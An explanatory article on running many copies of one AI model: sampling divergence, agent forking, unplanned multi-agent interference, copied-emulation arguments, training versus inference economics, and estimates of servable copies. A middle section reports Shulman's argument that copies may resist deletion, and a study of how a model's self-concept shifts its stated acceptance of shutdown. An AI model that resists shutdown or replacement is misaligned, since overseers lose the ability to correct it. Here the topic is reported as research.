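# Running many copies of one AI model: economics, compute limits and the risks of untested multi-agent systems

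## What is a copy of an AI model, and what do copies share?

A language model is a computer program that reads and writes text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in a file that can be copied exactly, and almost as easily as any other file. Whoever holds the file can run the same model in thousands or millions of sessions at once, given enough computing hardware. Each running session is called an instance, or copy, of the model. Companies run instances side by side because many customers want the model at the same time, and because several instances may finish a job that one would finish slowly or not at all. How much they gain depends a good deal on how alike the copies are.

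Models handle text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. An instance of a model produces each token from its context, which includes its standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and its own earlier output. It uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then chooses one by sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sampling as a random selection according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the context, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is; at 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

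The server stores intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole context for every token. For each token, the cache holds a key, which indexes the kind of information there, and a value, which is the information itself. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate in *Where is the Mind?* that in Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Only the context and the cache change during a session; the weights stay the same.

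Counting copies, or instances, of a model means counting sessions, not files or chips. Beckmann and Butlin point out that successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in different states, while a single chip may serve many conversations in parallel.

An instance becomes an agent when it pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes a request, say to open a file or run a test, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes into the context, and the model continues from there. *Work with sessions*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, defines a session as the accumulated history of the prompt, every tool call with its result, and every response.

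### One repair, two copies

Suppose an agent is repairing a program that misreads dates in spreadsheets. After an hour it has read thirty files, reproduced the fault and traced it to the parser, which converts typed text into dates and is mistaking the day for the month. Everything the agent has learned about the fault is in its context rather than its weights, so the user can duplicate it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can copy an agent by forking it. The fork starts with the same standing instructions, tools, model and message history as the original. According to Anthropic, the fork's first request reuses the original's cache, which makes it cheaper than briefing a new instance. Anthropic turned fork mode on by default for interactive sessions in August 2026. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents with other software, would add forking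 to that protocol.

At the moment of the fork, the two instances are identical in everything that affects the next token. If both received the same message and the computation were exactly repeatable, they would write the same reply and request the same tool. They would continue to produce the same output as long as the tool returned the same result to each.

In practice, copies given the same task diverge almost immediately. Bjarnason and colleagues, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), compared repeated runs of coding agents on identical tasks. For one model at its default temperature of 1.0, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token. Setting the temperature to 0, which should remove chance, only moved the median to the 56th. Thinking Machines Lab traces the remaining variation to the server, which processes many users' requests in batches whose size varies with the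 load. A different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order slightly changes the total. Sometimes that is enough to change which token ranks highest. From there the two contexts differ, so every later prediction starts from a different input. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a way to remove this effect and get exactly repeatable output, even with random sampling, at an average slowdown of about 34%.

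Copies that produce different words may still make the same repair, though. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) describes the closest research counterpart to the forked session. The researchers restarted a coding agent several times from the same midpoint of a recorded run. The continuations took different actions at some points, but at others the agent was effectively deterministic, so the researchers had to substitute an alternative action to see what would follow.

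*SWE-Trail* (2026) examines which differences decide success by comparing a solved and an unsolved run of the same problem and using a language model to find the earliest lasting difference that mattered. In the 44 cases where the model found one, the runs differed in their hypothesis about the fault, how they implemented the change or how they checked it. The model could see which run had succeeded, so its judgements are only a plausible interpretation. In the date example, such a difference would arise when one copy keeps looking for the fault in the parser and the other turns to the spreadsheet's regional settings.

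If the user then tells the original to rewrite the parser and the fork to draft tests for it, the copies diverge from that instruction onward, not just by chance. Both still work from the same thirty files and the same diagnosis. But if the original finds a second fault half an hour later, in the handling of leap years, the fork has no record of it until a person or a program passes it on, because the weights don't carry information from one session to the other.

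Both copies would inherit any wrong diagnosis in their shared history. Starting a fresh instance helps, and Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends one that has not seen the earlier discussion when the user wants an unbiased analysis. But a fresh instance still has the same weights, including any blind spots in them, so copies can make the same mistake without communicating.

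A model's weights determine much of each copy's skill. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents handle ten successive requests to change a web application, includes three full runs of several commercial models. The standard deviation of the overall score between runs was 0.004 for one model and about 0.025 for the least stable models, while the gaps between tiers of models were 0.05 or more. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, but one copy's score appears to be a fair guide to another's.

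Copies also share working habits. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) uses six measures of how an agent works, including the number of actions it takes and the share that explore the code. When the researchers split repeated runs of one configuration into two halves, the halves differed on three or more measures in under 1% of splits. Pairs of different configurations, matched for their results, differed that much in 96.7% of cases. A configuration in this study includes more than a set of weights, so not all of the similarity between runs comes from the model.

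Dispositions are less settled than these figures might suggest. The philosopher David Chalmers, as summarised by Beckmann and Butlin, notes that the same model behaves in wildly different ways in different contexts. Strictly, copies share a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given a context. Two forks of the date repair will behave much alike because their contexts are nearly the same. An instance that has spent the day arguing with a hostile user may behave quite differently, even though it has the same weights.

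### Attempts, teams and unplanned systems

Operators run copies in more than one way, and it matters whether the copies can affect one another. The simplest arrangement is a set of independent attempts. A user starts ten instances on the date fault, no instance sees another's work, and a person or an automatic test picks the repair to keep. The random divergence is useful here because ten identical runs would all produce the same repair.

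In a designed team, an orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Code's main agent sends separate subagents to study a program's login, database and interface code at the same time, then combines their findings. A subagent normally starts with a fresh context and a short written brief, and only its final result returns to the main conversation. Subagents can start further subagents, down to a fixed limit of five levels. Someone designed the team's lines of communication and can review them if something goes wrong.

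Agents that different people deploy separately may also meet in a shared environment. For example, two colleagues might work in one project folder, where one has an agent repairing the date fault and the other has asked an agent to clear out old code. Neither agent's instructions mention the other agent. The cleaning agent deletes a function that nothing seems to use, which makes the repairing agent's tests fail. The repairing agent treats the failure as another symptom of the date fault and rewrites a part of the program that was working. The rewrite leaves more code unused, and the cleaning agent deletes that too.

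This is a multi-agent system because each agent's outputs affect the other, though nobody set out to build one. Testing either agent alone would not have revealed the exchange. The example is invented, but agents can affect each other this way. Anthropic's documentation warns that a fork copies the conversation but not the files, so one agent's edits are visible to any session working in the same directory. Ten attempts that are meant to be independent have the same problem if they run in one folder. Developers can prevent this by giving each agent its own working copy of the code, but the agents may still share a database, a mailbox or a website.

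### From copied brains to copied models

Long before today's language models, the economist Robin Hanson set out much of the argument about copied workers in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). He supposed that artificial intelligence might prove so hard to build that engineers would first learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer, an "upload". An upload could be written into a second artificial brain while the first kept running, creating two identical minds that would then diverge as their experiences differed. Hanson asked which copies the law should punish for the crime of one. He also noted that a large family of copies would have less diversity of thought, a handicap in trades that depend on creativity.

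Hanson saw the contrast with hiring as central. He argued that uploaded copies need no upbringing or professional training, so the economics of training them might resemble those of software, with a large upfront cost to recoup from sales. Years later he told Gizmodo that people "take decades to build" and "must be trained individually". In his book *The Age of Em*, an emulated worker trains for a job once and is then copied a million times.

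Much of this applies to the agent with the date fault. A firm that hires a second programmer for the repair has to find one, pay for the weeks of settling in, and spare the first programmer to explain the thirty files. A fork inherits all of the first agent's context, including its unfinished thoughts, which no human handover achieves. But the new programmer has a different education and may therefore doubt the diagnosis. A programmer who repaired the parser in March will also probably remember it in June, whereas an instance's experience is lost when its session ends unless something saves it. Claude Code offers a notes file as a modest substitute for learning. According to Anthropic, a subagent with this feature starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes in its context, whichever limit comes first.

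In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman proposed saving an emulated worker at a moment of peak productivity, starting a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and deleting the copy afterwards. Every copy would begin with the motives and loyalties of the saved original. Experience might change them, but deleting each copy after a limited time would prevent such drift. Because a copy of a person may not want to be deleted, Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He made the same argument about intelligent software in general at a seminar in Oxford in January 2010.

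Today's language models fit parts of this story surprisingly well. The ordinary way to use them is now to start an instance from a fixed state, give it a short job and discard it. The reasoning behind the story transfers less well, because it assumes the copies are human. A critique of *The Age of Em* at Econlib (2016) describes the typical inference: people do a certain thing in a certain situation, emulations are copies of people, so emulations will do it too. Whether or not this inference holds for emulations, it doesn't support conclusions about language models, which are not copies of any person. Hanson's uploads also consider whether a copy's life would be worth living before they agree to make one, whereas the operator of a language model decides how many sessions to run.

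Drift also works differently. Shulman's emulations would change gradually, in the same brain model that holds their skills. A language model's weights do not change in use, so a new session starts without any drift from earlier ones. But a few pages of unusual context can alter an instance's behaviour at once, and resetting it does not help if the next task includes the same pages.

It is unclear what counts as one individual. In the usual account of emulated people, each running simulation is one mind. For language models, philosophers have proposed several candidates, including the weights, the hardware and the single conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the individual is a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. On that view, the date repair involved one individual before lunch and two after it.

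Training can change whether a model identifies a copy as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five openly available models whether another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of responses were yes. They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" in a particular way. After this training, 70% of responses were yes when "I" meant the weights, and none were when it meant the running instance.

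The training also changed the models' answers to a question close to Shulman's problem. Before training, the models approved of being shut down in favour of an identical deployment in 47% of responses. After training, the version that identified with its weights approved in 74%. Shulman suggested that experiments in education could strengthen an emulation's willingness to sacrifice itself, and here a small set of dialogues about the meaning of "I" substantially increased the stated willingness. These were choices in written scenarios, however, and an agent in the middle of real work might act differently.

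## How does copying change the economics of AI?

Training a large model costs far more than running one more copy of it. Training is a fixed cost because the developer pays the same amount for it whether the model does one task or a billion. The marginal cost is what the developer pays to run the model for one more task, mostly for chips and electricity.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and $2 running it for each task. Over 10 million tasks, training adds $100 to each one, so the average cost is $102. Over 10 billion tasks, training adds only ten cents to each one, and the average cost falls to $2.10.

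The number of tasks a model will run also determines how much training is worth buying. At 10 billion tasks, spending a second $1 billion on training pays off if the better model saves more than ten cents a task. At 10 million tasks, it would have to save more than $100 a task, which is impossible when a task costs $2 to run. Human education is closer to the 10 million case, because each person's schooling serves only one career.

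### Train once, deploy many

A developer can train an AI model once and then run many copies of it, which the research organisation Epoch AI calls "train-once-deploy-many". Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Developers often train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes only a few dozen. A developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies. It can also train a better model on its larger stock of chips, so that each copy gets more done.

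Epoch turns this into a production function, f(T, I), which gives the output from an amount T of training compute and an amount I of inference compute, the computation spent on running the model. The function rests on two assumptions:

- For a given model, output is proportional to inference compute. Twice as many copies produce twice as much.
- Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. If they divide training compute by x, they can restore the output by multiplying inference compute by x to the power c.

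If c is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much inference to do the same work. Developers already trade one for the other. They use more inference in place of training when they generate many answers and select the best. They use more training to reduce inference when they distill a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs.

Setting x = T in the second assumption reduces training compute to one unit and gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, output with one unit of training compute is proportional to inference compute, so f(T, I) is proportional to I × T^c. Doubling both training and inference compute therefore multiplies output by 2^(1+c).

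Epoch's earlier work suggests that the exponent c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. A smaller exponent gives a smaller increase. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that output is the number of copies times their quality, and that quality grows as training compute to the power 0.3. Doubling both kinds of compute then multiplies output by 2 × 2^0.3, or about 2.46. Any exponent above zero produces increasing returns, but the difference between 2.46 and 4 compounds quickly over several doublings.

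In practice, training compute can be traded for inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch shows that returns increase despite this limit if the trade holds as long as the ratio of training to inference compute stays within fixed bounds. Epoch concludes that returns increase for some number of doublings and then stop increasing, because enough doublings would imply producing a token with less than one arithmetic operation.

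Epoch also considers a hypothetical economy in which AI systems manufacture computer chips and put all their output into making more. A fixed share of the chips trains models and the rest run them. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training compute also doubles and the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch admits that the scenario is unrealistic, partly because the chips never wear out. But the scenario isolates the difference from a human economy, which can improve its methods through research but cannot copy its researchers.

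### Inside a firm

A company that needs a thousand excellent programmers will probably run out of excellent applicants, but if one of its programmers is an AI model, every copy of that model is just as skilled. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel builds on this idea in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay about companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. He is "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

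Patel imagines Google with a million copies of AIs equivalent to its best engineers, including their judgement and unwritten knowledge. The company could also copy whole teams that work well together, or replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. Because the cost of training is spread across all the copies, he argues, Google could sensibly give them far deeper expertise than any employee has, including doctorates in every relevant field. The second billion dollars of training in the earlier example pays off for the same reason.

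In such a firm, a role costs only the compute it uses, so the expensive roles would be those that justify a lot of thinking. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year running its AI chief executive, which could simulate years of market conditions before making a decision.

Anything the firm teaches the model can also reach every copy at once, but the cost depends on the method. If a shop changes its refund policy, it can add the new policy to its support agents' standing instructions, and every new session will have it. Processing the extra text raises the marginal cost of each session. Alternatively, the developer can train the policy into the weights, a fixed cost spread across all later copies.

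Copying a model copies its skills with existing technology, but lessons that one copy learns on the job are harder to spread because they stay in one session's context. Patel expects future firms to merge what their copies learn into a central model, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". That merging would need new technology.

Patel also expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because organising work internally avoids the cost of bargaining for it on the market. Copies that coordinate easily would extend that advantage. Patel sees a limit to this growth, though, because a firm that does everything internally may lose touch with the market, where profits and losses show whether its plans work.

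Patel also claims that copies would have no interests apart from the firm's, so the firm would avoid the conflict of interest with its workers that economists call the principal-agent problem. This assumes that training has given the model the right aims. If it hasn't, the firm would copy the wrong aims into every department. He does expect the problem to get worse between the AI managers and the shareholders, who would understand far less about the business than the managers.

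### The pull towards large developers

Fixed costs favour whoever can spread them most widely. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* measures this effect for computer vision, where a firm has to pay to adapt a general system to its own work. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000, and checking food quality makes up about 6% of their work. Automating the checks would save around $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A large industrial bakery might save more than it spends. The researchers call the break-even point the minimum viable scale.

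In one study of computer vision, automation was worthwhile at the estimated costs for only 23% of the pay that US workers receive for vision tasks. The share could reach 88% if suppliers sold systems across whole industries at competitive prices. The study therefore predicts that customers and data will concentrate on a few platforms, with a risk of natural monopolies, markets in which one supplier can serve everyone most cheaply. Language models may need less adaptation than these vision systems because they can take on many new jobs from written instructions, but a firm still has to connect them to its files and check their work.

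A large market can support several developers at little extra cost, provided that training costs stay the same, so scale alone does not guarantee a monopoly. In the earlier illustration, one developer serving all 10 billion tasks has an average cost of $2.10 per task. If two identical developers each train a model and split the market, the average rises only to $2.20. With fifty developers, it would be $7.

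Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. A developer with more customers can justify a larger training budget, and the better model may then attract more customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals don't separate training from running the models, but few companies can raise that much for either purpose.

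Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so any company with suitable hardware can run the models without paying for the original training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the cost of obtaining those scores. As of November 2025, open models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models more often achieved the highest scores.

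Competition of this kind can make the cost of training hard to recover. If rivals drive the price in the illustration down to the $2 running cost, the developer recovers none of the $1 billion it spent on training, however many tasks it sells. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises this objection to forecasts of explosive growth. Developers have to pay for training out of the profit on running models, and the article describes "strong headwinds" to making money from selling tokens.

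### When extra copies add less value

Epoch's formula measures output and assumes prices stay stable as output grows. In a real market, a large increase in work would probably lower its price. If twice as many copies do twice as many tasks, but the developer has to cut the price per task by 40% to sell them all, revenue rises by only 20%. If the price falls by more than half, revenue shrinks.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of whether there is work for the hundreds of millions of agents that new hardware could support, more than the number of workers in the United States. Lower prices will create some of that work, since people will buy analysis or software that was never worth a professional's fee, though how much they will buy is uncertain.

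If AI agents prove very useful, demand for them may also raise the cost of running each copy. The newsletter Import AI points to a later essay in which Patel argues that computing power might become ten or more times more expensive in the coming years, as AI systems bid up its price.

A more basic limit is that copying a model does not give it new skills. Epoch's second assumption is that more inference can make up for less training, but this seems not to hold for some tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of extra inference had allowed before. Running more copies of the earlier model would not have made those tasks possible.

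Such tasks still make up a large part of paid work. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, tests agents on real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it. Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Epoch tested six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks and reported in November 2026 that none met its standard for an employee.

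The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% also shows why this limit may not hold back copying for long. Once a developer trains a model that can do a new kind of project, it can offer that skill to every customer at once.

### What does a completed task cost?

Where a model can do the work, running it often appears to cost far less than a person's wage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at tasks at a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Redwood found that frontier models attempted these tasks for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this percentage had not risen as the models improved. It attributes the models' rising running costs to longer tasks.

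Failures reduce the saving. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task and the model costs $3. If the model fails half the time and a person redoes each failure, the average cost is $53. Checking every result for $10 raises it to $63. This is still cheaper than hiring a person for every task, but most of the remaining cost is human labour, which copying the model does not reduce.

Costs also differ between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports an average cost per data-analysis task of $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, roughly 150 times the cost with a GLM model (about $0.055), at list prices from October 2026. The comparison does not control for the quality of the results.

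Researchers disagree about how quickly the cost of a given level of performance is falling. The price per token is a poor guide, because newer models often generate many more tokens while reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues instead multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They estimated that, among models offering the best value, the cost of achieving the same score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms.

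Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can occur together. In the paper's example, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly higher score requires a hundred times more of it. Redwood's explanation doesn't fully account for the rise in cost, because the benchmark questions stayed the same. The newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

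*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline using 21,024 posted prices. Prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year, because developers mostly improve value by releasing a better model at a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated the price per token at a constant level of capability, which fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). This price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

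A 40% fall divides the price by about 1.7, compared with 5 to 10 in the other study. Part of the gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues focused on the best-value models, while Zhu's index covers all the models in the sample, including those that are poor value. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest listing above a given level of capability, the price still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The studies also cover different periods and measure capability differently. Zhu's estimate depends on the benchmarks used, too. Removing six that may have leaked into models' training data slows the estimated decline, though it barely changes the ranking of models.

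Zhu's data don't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, included a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew in the November revision. The calculation applied token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, to every earlier month. One of the revised series rises and another falls, and all of the intervals are consistent with a change in either direction.

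Zhu's paper therefore does not contradict the rapid declines others report for completed tasks. For example, *The plunging price of thought*, a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate.

The evidence for a steep fall in prices is strongest for science and mathematics questions with definite answers, and much weaker for agents that repair software. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of such repairs, Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for the best-value models. Their central estimate was that prices fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% interval ran from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

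If the cost of running the $2 task in the first illustration fell by 80% each year, it would be eight cents after two years. Training would still add ten cents per task at 10 billion tasks, so it would become the larger part of the cost and strengthen the advantage of size. For a customer who always switches to the most capable model, the running cost could rise instead.

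## How many copies can be run at once?

The number of copies a company can run depends on its chips, the model and how fast each copy has to work. Companies seldom disclose enough for a direct count. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated the number for OpenAI, with a median of 7 million "digital workers". The true figure could easily be ten times smaller or larger, partly because nobody knows how many tokens make up a day's work.

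### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI began its calculation, published in October 2025, by estimating from press reports that OpenAI had as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a unit of comparison. About 44% of this, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, ran models for users, and the rest went to training and experiments.

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision additions or multiplications a second, so 480,000 H100s could in principle do about 8 × 10^25 in a day. But chips running a language model spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch assumed they reach 5% to 30% of their peak, which leaves around 10^25 operations a day.

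Epoch guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, uses between 50 and 300 billion of its weights for each token. Each of those weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch's second approach was to estimate tokens from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each that makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for businesses that reach the model through their own software gives 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. It also compared this estimate with Google's total of 980 trillion tokens processed in a month, or about 32 trillion a day. The comparison is loose because Google's total probably includes tokens its models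 read as well as those they write.

Epoch then used two methods to convert tokens into days of human work. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour.

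| Basis of the conversion | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch combined the two conversions because the right rate varies widely between tasks. For instance, GPT-5 can translate a text in far fewer tokens than a person would spend thinking about it. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

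A digital worker in this sense is an amount of output per day, not a running session. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, which 4.4 million sessions could produce at 50 tokens a second each. At 100 tokens a second, half as many sessions would be enough, but the number of digital workers would stay the same.

The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. OpenAI was also using the chips to serve ChatGPT's users, and it would have had to turn those users away to use the chips for other work.

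Epoch compared its result with an older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, 10^25 operations a day would support about 100,000 brains. Epoch calls this "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million workers, is only about 70 times larger. A 500-fold gap would require an estimate of about 50 million. The article's abstract mentions "tens of millions", so the multiple may be left over from an earlier version.

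Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses a different conversion, based on the prices of tokens and chips, and gets a similar answer to Epoch's. It estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, 480,000 H100s running all day would do the work of 2.9 million people. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations rely on measurements of software and research-engineering tasks, which may be a poor guide to other work.

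The definition of a worker can easily affect the estimate more than the amount of hardware does. 01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, slightly fewer than Epoch's median for OpenAI alone. It assumes that each worker generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, which is 12 times as many tokens as Epoch assigns each worker in its conversion from human thought.

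OpenAI has added chips since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the share used to run models stayed the same, along with everything else in the October estimate, the median would rise to about 11 million workers.

### Reusing the chips that trained the model

A developer that has just finished training a model already has the chips to run a great many copies of it. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token of training text: 2 to make a prediction and about 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. Generating a token takes only the 2 operations for prediction, so the computation used to train on one token can generate about three tokens.

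Suppose a developer trains a dense model, one that uses all of its weights for every token, on 15 trillion tokens. The same computation could generate 45 trillion tokens. This holds for a model of any size, because a larger one needs proportionally more computation both to train and to run. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second without stopping produces about 315 million tokens in a year, so 45 trillion tokens would keep about 143,000 copies writing for a year. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 520,000 copies at once.

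Real serving falls well short of this. In training, the whole text is available in advance, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel, whereas a running copy must generate its tokens one at a time. If the chips reached 40% of their peak in training but only 10% in serving, the number of copies would fall from 143,000 to about 36,000. The copies also need computation to read instructions, files and tool results, and generating each token takes more computation when the context is long. The developer will also want to keep some chips for training its next model.

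Earlier forecasts applied this reasoning to training runs far larger than any at the time. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the writer Holden Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that the kind of computing cluster he projected for about 2027 could run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

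AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. This would take only 6% of the company's computing power, but the forecast assumes specialised chips and large gains in algorithmic efficiency. All three forecasts concern systems more capable than any that existed at the time. They can't be ranked by the number of copies alone, since a million copies at 50 times human speed might do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed.

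### Why memory often runs out first

To generate one token, a server has to move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. If only one session is running, the server reads every weight just to use it once. Operators avoid this waste by batching, which means processing many sessions together so that they share each read of the weights.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a dense model on a single chip with short contexts. The time per token is the larger of two quantities:

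- p × N / B, the time to read N weights of p bytes each at a memory bandwidth of B bytes a second
- 2 × N × b / C, the time to do the arithmetic for b sessions at C operations a second

The chip reads the model's weights from memory and does the arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long each step takes. While reading is slower, adding a session doesn't slow the others. The two take equal time when the number of sessions, b, is p × C / (2 × B), where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C is the chip's operations per second and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For an H100, that is about 300 sessions. Beyond that, each added session slows all the others without making tokens any cheaper.

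Batching saves a lot of money in practice. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut costs by a factor of 2.6. Costs fall most steeply when the first few sessions join a nearly idle server.

Agents with long contexts benefit less from batching because of the KV cache, which is each session's working memory. Sessions in a batch can share each read of the model's weights, but apart from any history they have in common, each needs its own cache. The server has to read that whole cache for every token it generates in the session.

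As an illustration, a server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes a second. If it runs a dense model with 100 GB of weights and each agent's cache takes up 10 GB, the server reads 110 GB per token for a single agent, which it can do 244 times a second. Each further agent adds 10 GB to the amount read, and the memory is full at 54 agents.

| Agents | GB read per step | Tokens a second, each agent | Tokens a second, all agents |
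|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 244 | 244 |
| 10 | 200 | 134 | 1,340 |
| 27 | 370 | 72 | 1,956 |
| 54 | 640 | 42 | 2,261 |

Going from one agent to 54 raises total output about ninefold and cuts each agent's speed to about a sixth. Most of that gain comes from the first 27 agents, and doubling the number to 54 adds only 16% to the total. The arithmetic circuits are almost idle across this whole range. Even with 54 agents, the server takes 24 milliseconds to read the data for each step but less than one to do the arithmetic on the weights.

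The operator has to choose between a few fast copies and many slow ones. In the earlier date repair, each step depends on the last, so the user would rather have one agent running at 244 tokens a second than 54 agents running at 42 each. For a thousand unrelated repairs with no deadline, the full server is better value.

Smaller caches let a server run more agents and run them faster. If each cache took up 1 GB instead of 10, the server could hold 540 agents, each still writing 42 tokens a second. Some developers therefore compress the cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the serving of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model whose compressed cache takes up only around 0.28 GB for a context of about 8,500 tokens.

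The limit is sometimes processing speed rather than memory. In the same analysis, when users send Kimi 8,000 new tokens and receive 1,000 back, the total output of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users, because the chips are already calculating as fast as they can. With 25,000 new tokens per request, this happens at only 130 users. Reading new text takes a lot of arithmetic because the server has to build the cache for every token.

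Agents mostly reread old text. According to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Tom's Hardware), more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, come from prompts already in the cache. These tokens need little new arithmetic, but they have to stay in memory. An agent far into a long task is therefore closer to the illustrative server than to Epoch's example.

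Erdil argues that memory capacity rarely limits efficient Nvidia systems, because the speed of reading memory becomes the limit first. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB, so a server that fills its memory can generate at most about 42 tokens a second for each session. An operator who promised each session 100 tokens a second could run only 16 agents on the illustrative server and would leave more than half of its memory empty.

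But this argument applies only to sessions that are writing. An agent waiting for a ten-minute test to finish writes nothing, and its cache still takes up space. The operator can move the cache to slower memory or delete it and rebuild it later, but either choice takes time. With many waiting agents, a server can run out of space while it still has spare bandwidth.

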